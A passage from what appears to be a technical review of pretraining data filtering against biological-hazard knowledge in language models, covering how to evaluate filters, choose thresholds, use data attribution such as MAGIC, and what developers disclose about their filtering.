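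Keeping questions private stops outside developers from fitting filters to them and keeps the answers out of training data. Li and colleagues checked their unlearning method on 122 private questions, but these are only partly independent because they came from the same project as the public ones and may share some source papers with the text used for unlearning. With 122 questions, a score of 30 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Selection bias can also still occur if the owner of the private questions uses them to compare many filters in turn.

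Held-out text should come from types of sources that the filter's builders did not use. If they worked mainly from scientific papers, the team could measure loss on textbook chapters, laboratory manuals and forum posts about the same hazard. Measuring loss on harmless text from each source would show whether the filtered model was merely unfamiliar with the format. If the filtered model did worse than the baseline on hazardous papers but matched it on hazardous forum posts, the filter probably missed informal explanations of the hazard.

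## Using both kinds of measurement to develop a filter

A developer tunes a hazard filter by adjusting its classifier, blocklist and threshold to improve a score. That score can come from labelled documents or from trained models, and there are serious arguments for both.

### The case for tuning on labelled documents

The argument has three premises:

1. A developer has many possible filters to compare but can afford to train only a few models.
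2. Labelled documents can rank all of those filters, while trained models can rank only a few.
3. When two filters remove the same amount of text, the one that removes more of the hazardous text leaves the model with less hazardous knowledge.

If these are true, testing many filters on labelled documents will find a better filter than testing a few by training models. Reviewers can also read each text that the filter got wrong, whereas a drop in a model's score doesn't show which text caused it. The labels don't depend on one set of questions, and the score is more precise. A recall of 98 percent on the 10,809 hazardous documents in O'Brien and colleagues' test set has a standard error of about 0.13 points if the documents are independent, compared with 1.6 points for a model's accuracy on 868 questions.

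Critics can dispute the third premise because a label records what a text is about, not how much a model learns from it. In Chen and colleagues' study, the classifier with the highest F1 made the filter worse. If the labels mark the wrong text, a precise score will only make the developer more confident in a wrong ranking.

Defenders of classifier accuracy can reply that this classifier's F1 was measured on model-written exam answers, and that better classifiers generally made better filters when Rathi and Radford kept the amount of removed text fixed. This reply works for large differences between classifiers but is weaker for small ones, because a few influential documents could outweigh a small difference in recall.

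### The case for tuning on trained models

This argument starts from the purpose of the filter:

1. A hazard filter exists to limit what the trained model can do.
2. A developer who tunes hard on a stand-in for a goal will keep improving the stand-in after it has stopped tracking the goal.
3. Labels are a stand-in, while a test of the trained model measures the goal itself.

Chen and colleagues aim to lower the model's scores on tests of harmful ability as much as possible while lowering its scores on tests of harmless ability as little as possible.

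The third premise is the weak one here too. A small model's score on multiple-choice questions is also a proxy, and a noisy one, for how much a much larger model could help an attacker. A developer who tunes the filter on that score will partly fit the filter to the particular questions and to random variation in the scores.

Errors in measuring a trained model's capability are easier to find than errors in the labelling rules used to measure classifier accuracy. More training runs reduce the noise, and testing with new questions can reveal that a filter only fits the old ones. Labelling more documents by the same rules can't show that the rules mark the wrong text. This is a good reason to use trained models to test whether a filter works, but not to use them for the whole search, because the differences between good filters are often smaller than the differences between runs.

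A developer can therefore use labelled documents to search for a good filter, then check the results with trained models. Published studies have each carried out parts of this procedure, and the four steps below combine their methods.

### Screening classifiers on real documents

The team first ranks its classifiers on documents from the training data itself. A random sample would contain very few hazardous documents, but the team doesn't need to find everything that a classifier misses. If two classifiers remove the same number of documents, only the documents on which they disagree can affect which has the higher recall:

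difference in recall = (a − b) × D / H.

Here D is the number of documents that each classifier removes and the other keeps, a and b are the hazardous shares of those two groups, and H is the total number of hazardous documents. The team doesn't know H, but H is the same for both classifiers, so the classifier whose group has the larger hazardous share removes more of the hazardous documents.

Suppose classifiers A and B each remove 50,000 documents out of a million, and 40,000 of these are the same. Each then removes 10,000 that the other keeps. The team labels 500 from each group of 10,000 and finds 60 hazardous documents in A's sample and 30 in B's. Classifier A therefore removes about 600 more hazardous documents than B, and the difference between the two samples is more than three standard errors.

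This step catches classifiers that learned to recognise scientific papers or model-written answers and fail on ordinary web pages. It can't expose a hazard that every classifier misses, because the classifiers all agree on the documents that contain it.

### Comparing the survivors in small runs

The team then tests the best two or three classifiers in proxy runs. It sets each classifier to remove the same shares of tokens, trains small models on the filtered data, and measures their held-out loss on the forget and retain domains. Testing three classifiers at four removal shares with two seeds each takes 24 runs, and four baseline runs bring the total to 28. With models of 521 million parameters, all 28 runs together would take about 4 percent as much compute as one of O'Brien and colleagues' runs.

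A classifier can have good recall and still make a poor filter if the extra text it finds teaches the model little. This step catches this problem, as well as damage to neighbouring subjects. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that a developer may otherwise discover that a filter is bad only after a long training run and have to start again.

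The main weakness is that small models may learn little about the hazard even without a filter, so equal losses don't prove that the filters are equally good.

### Choosing the threshold from the trade-off curve

The same runs show how much harmless ability each classifier sacrifices at each removal share. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Tokens removed | Compute slowdown on the hazard | Compute ratio on neighbouring biology |
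|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 times | 0.99 |
| 5% | 8 times | 0.97 |
| 10% | 14 times | 0.93 |
| 20% | 17 times | 0.80 |

The team should decide how much harmless ability it will give up before it sees the results, then choose the strictest threshold within that limit. If it requires a compute ratio of at least 0.95, it would remove 5 percent of tokens. A developer who plans to release the weights might accept 0.93 and remove 10 percent. Removing 20 percent makes little sense here because it adds little protection and does much more damage to harmless ability.

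F1 can't reflect such preferences. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the threshold with the highest F1 would have left 15 percent of the medical documents in the training data. They chose to remove a fixed 20 percent of tokens instead.

Chen and colleagues chose their threshold, 0.939, from curves like these, and note that other uses may need a different trade-off. Filtering did not appear to lower four of their five measures of harmless ability. On the fifth, mathematics, it raised scores at some thresholds and lowered them at others. These changes are probably noise, so a team should be suspicious of a threshold that does much better than nearby ones.

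### Confirming the result on a larger model

Finally, the team trains two larger models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and tests both on questions not used to develop the filter. This catches three kinds of error: a rise in loss that reflected style more than knowledge, a threshold that fitted the small runs by luck, and an effect that changes with scale. Some of the questions should require open-ended answers or practical work, since the small models were probably too weak for such tests.

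With about 870 new questions and one pair of models, the smallest drop the team can reliably detect is about 6 points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between seeds. That precision is enough to confirm that a good filter works but not to choose between two good filters.

The steps will sometimes disagree.

| Disagreement | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier has higher recall, but forget loss is the same | The extra text repeats other text, or the small models learned too little about the hazard | Compare the baseline with a model trained on no known hazardous text; if they match, use larger models |
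| Forget loss rises, but the score on hazard questions doesn't fall | The filtered model lacks the style but knows the facts, or the questions cover textbook material | Measure loss on technical terms alone, and add harder questions |
| The score on hazard questions falls, but forget loss doesn't rise | The filter fits the questions, or the model got worse at answering questions in general | Write questions from other papers, and run a matched-removal control |
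| Only the larger model loses harmless ability | The filter removed text that is scarce in the full dataset | Loosen the threshold, or add harmless text from the same field |

Results from the larger model should take precedence over the earlier steps in deciding whether a filter works at all, as long as the difference exceeds the variation between runs. The earlier steps should count for more when choosing between two similar filters, because they can detect smaller differences.

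### Estimating what each text contributes

Data attribution estimates how much each training text changed a trained model's score. The estimate applies to a single text, as a label does, but it measures the text's effect on the model, so it combines the two kinds of metric. Chen and colleagues suggest it as a future basis for filtering, as do Rathi and Radford.

The direct method is to leave out one text, retrain the model and see how the score changes. That would take as many training runs as there are texts. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model:

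1. Measure the model's loss on the correct answers to the hazard questions, and calculate how that loss would change if each weight increased slightly. This list of numbers is called a gradient.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on one training text, which shows how training on that text pushes the weights.
3. Adjust the text's gradient for how strongly the rest of the training data would resist each change.
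4. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

For a training set of N texts, this gives

rise in question loss without the text ≈ (1/N) × g_question · H⁻¹ g_text,

where each g is a gradient and H is a matrix that describes the resistance in step 3.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and we ignore H and N. If the questions' gradient is (2, −1) and a text's gradient is (3, 1), their dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, so removing the text would raise the loss on the questions. For a text with a gradient of (1, 2), the dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so removing it would not change that loss, even though a classifier could give both texts the same label.

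Quirke and colleagues built Bergson, a free software library that offers several attribution methods. The most accurate, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of training to calculate how the final loss would change if a text had counted for slightly less. To test the methods, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the results of 400 retrained models, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

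| Method | What it works from | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | One saved copy of the model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One saved copy, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

TrackStar scales best to very large datasets but was the least accurate. Quirke and colleagues suggest methods like MAGIC for filtering biosecurity text, where accuracy matters most.

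### The Bergson case study

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, 85 percent of them from the collection of hazardous papers that accompanies WMDP and the rest from O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data. They then used MAGIC to estimate how much each token had helped the model on the robust subset of the WMDP biology questions.

To check the estimates, the team repeated the fine-tuning without the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens. The evaluation loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent.

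Most of the randomly removed tokens also came from hazardous papers, yet removing them hardly changed the model's performance. This is good evidence that a paper's subject label is a poor guide to how much a model learns from each part of it. But the effect was small in absolute terms. If the loss covers only the answer to each question, a rise of 0.062 means the probability of the correct answer fell by about 6 percent on average.

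The experiment also doesn't compare removing tokens by attribution with removing the same number using a classifier, which is the comparison a developer would most want. Quirke and colleagues do describe one such comparison for a different problem, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Filtering by attribution reduced the misbehaviour as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text, and in some cases more. This result for behaviour may not apply to knowledge.

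### Costs and limits of attribution

Calculating the gradient for a text takes about as much compute as training on it once. Scoring a pretraining dataset therefore takes at least as much compute as another training run of the same size, while O'Brien and colleagues' entire filtering pipeline used less than 1 percent of a training run's compute. MAGIC also has to go back through the model's earlier states from training. Most developers of open-weight models release only the final state, so outsiders can use MAGIC on those models only for their own fine-tuning.

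Repeated facts are a more basic problem for these methods, which all assume that the effect of removing a group of texts is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. If a hundred documents describe the same dangerous technique, removing any one of them has almost no effect, so each may get a score near zero. A filter based on those scores could keep all hundred, while a classifier that recognises the subject would remove them.

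Attribution also depends on the questions used to measure influence. A filter based on influence over WMDP answers would be fitted to WMDP even more closely than a blocklist drawn from the benchmark's source papers, so the final test would need different questions.

For now, attribution seems more useful for checking a classifier than for replacing one. A team could score a sample of the training data with a small model, then read the influential texts that the classifier kept and the uninfluential ones that it removed. Both would make good examples for the classifier's next version.

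Better attribution would also help with a wider problem. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, or how to scale up reliable methods for deciding what to filter.

### What developers disclose about their filters

The public documents for several released models contain much less about filtering than the research papers do. Anthropic's (2026) summaries of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each mention filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", but don't describe what the classifiers look for or how accurate they are. Anthropic treats all three models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it deploys them with safeguards against such use. The company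 therefore could not rule out this ability, whatever filtering it did. Without scores for unfiltered versions of the models, readers can't tell whether the filtering reduced it.

In a separate research post, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). This cut makes the filters' effect harder to measure, because the models would have learned less ordinary biology even without filtering. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that such results are hard to compare, because developers often don't report how much data they filtered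 or how much compute they used to do so.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives detailed test results for the finished version of Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection. Beam scored 61 percent on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. A score of 31 percent is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. Reflection compares Beam with other companies' models to judge whether releasing it adds to the existing risk, not to measure the effect of filtering.

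A researcher on *Deep Ignorance* told Fortune (2025) that companies keep pretraining details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. But a developer could publish useful figures without releasing its blocklist or any hazardous text. These include the share of tokens removed, the filter's recall on a labelled sample of real training data, and the test scores of a small filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

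### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering works against some undesired capabilities, and that it works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. They list high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles, and note that all three are worse because internet text is in many languages. An earlier update in the same series, the International AI Safety Report (2025), adds that the datasets are so large that it is difficult to ensure a filter has removed every harmful text.

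Bengio and colleagues write that a key gap in the evidence on open-weight models is how well filtering and other technical safeguards prevent misuse in the real world. Filling that gap would take tests in which people try to misuse the released model, using further training and outside documents.
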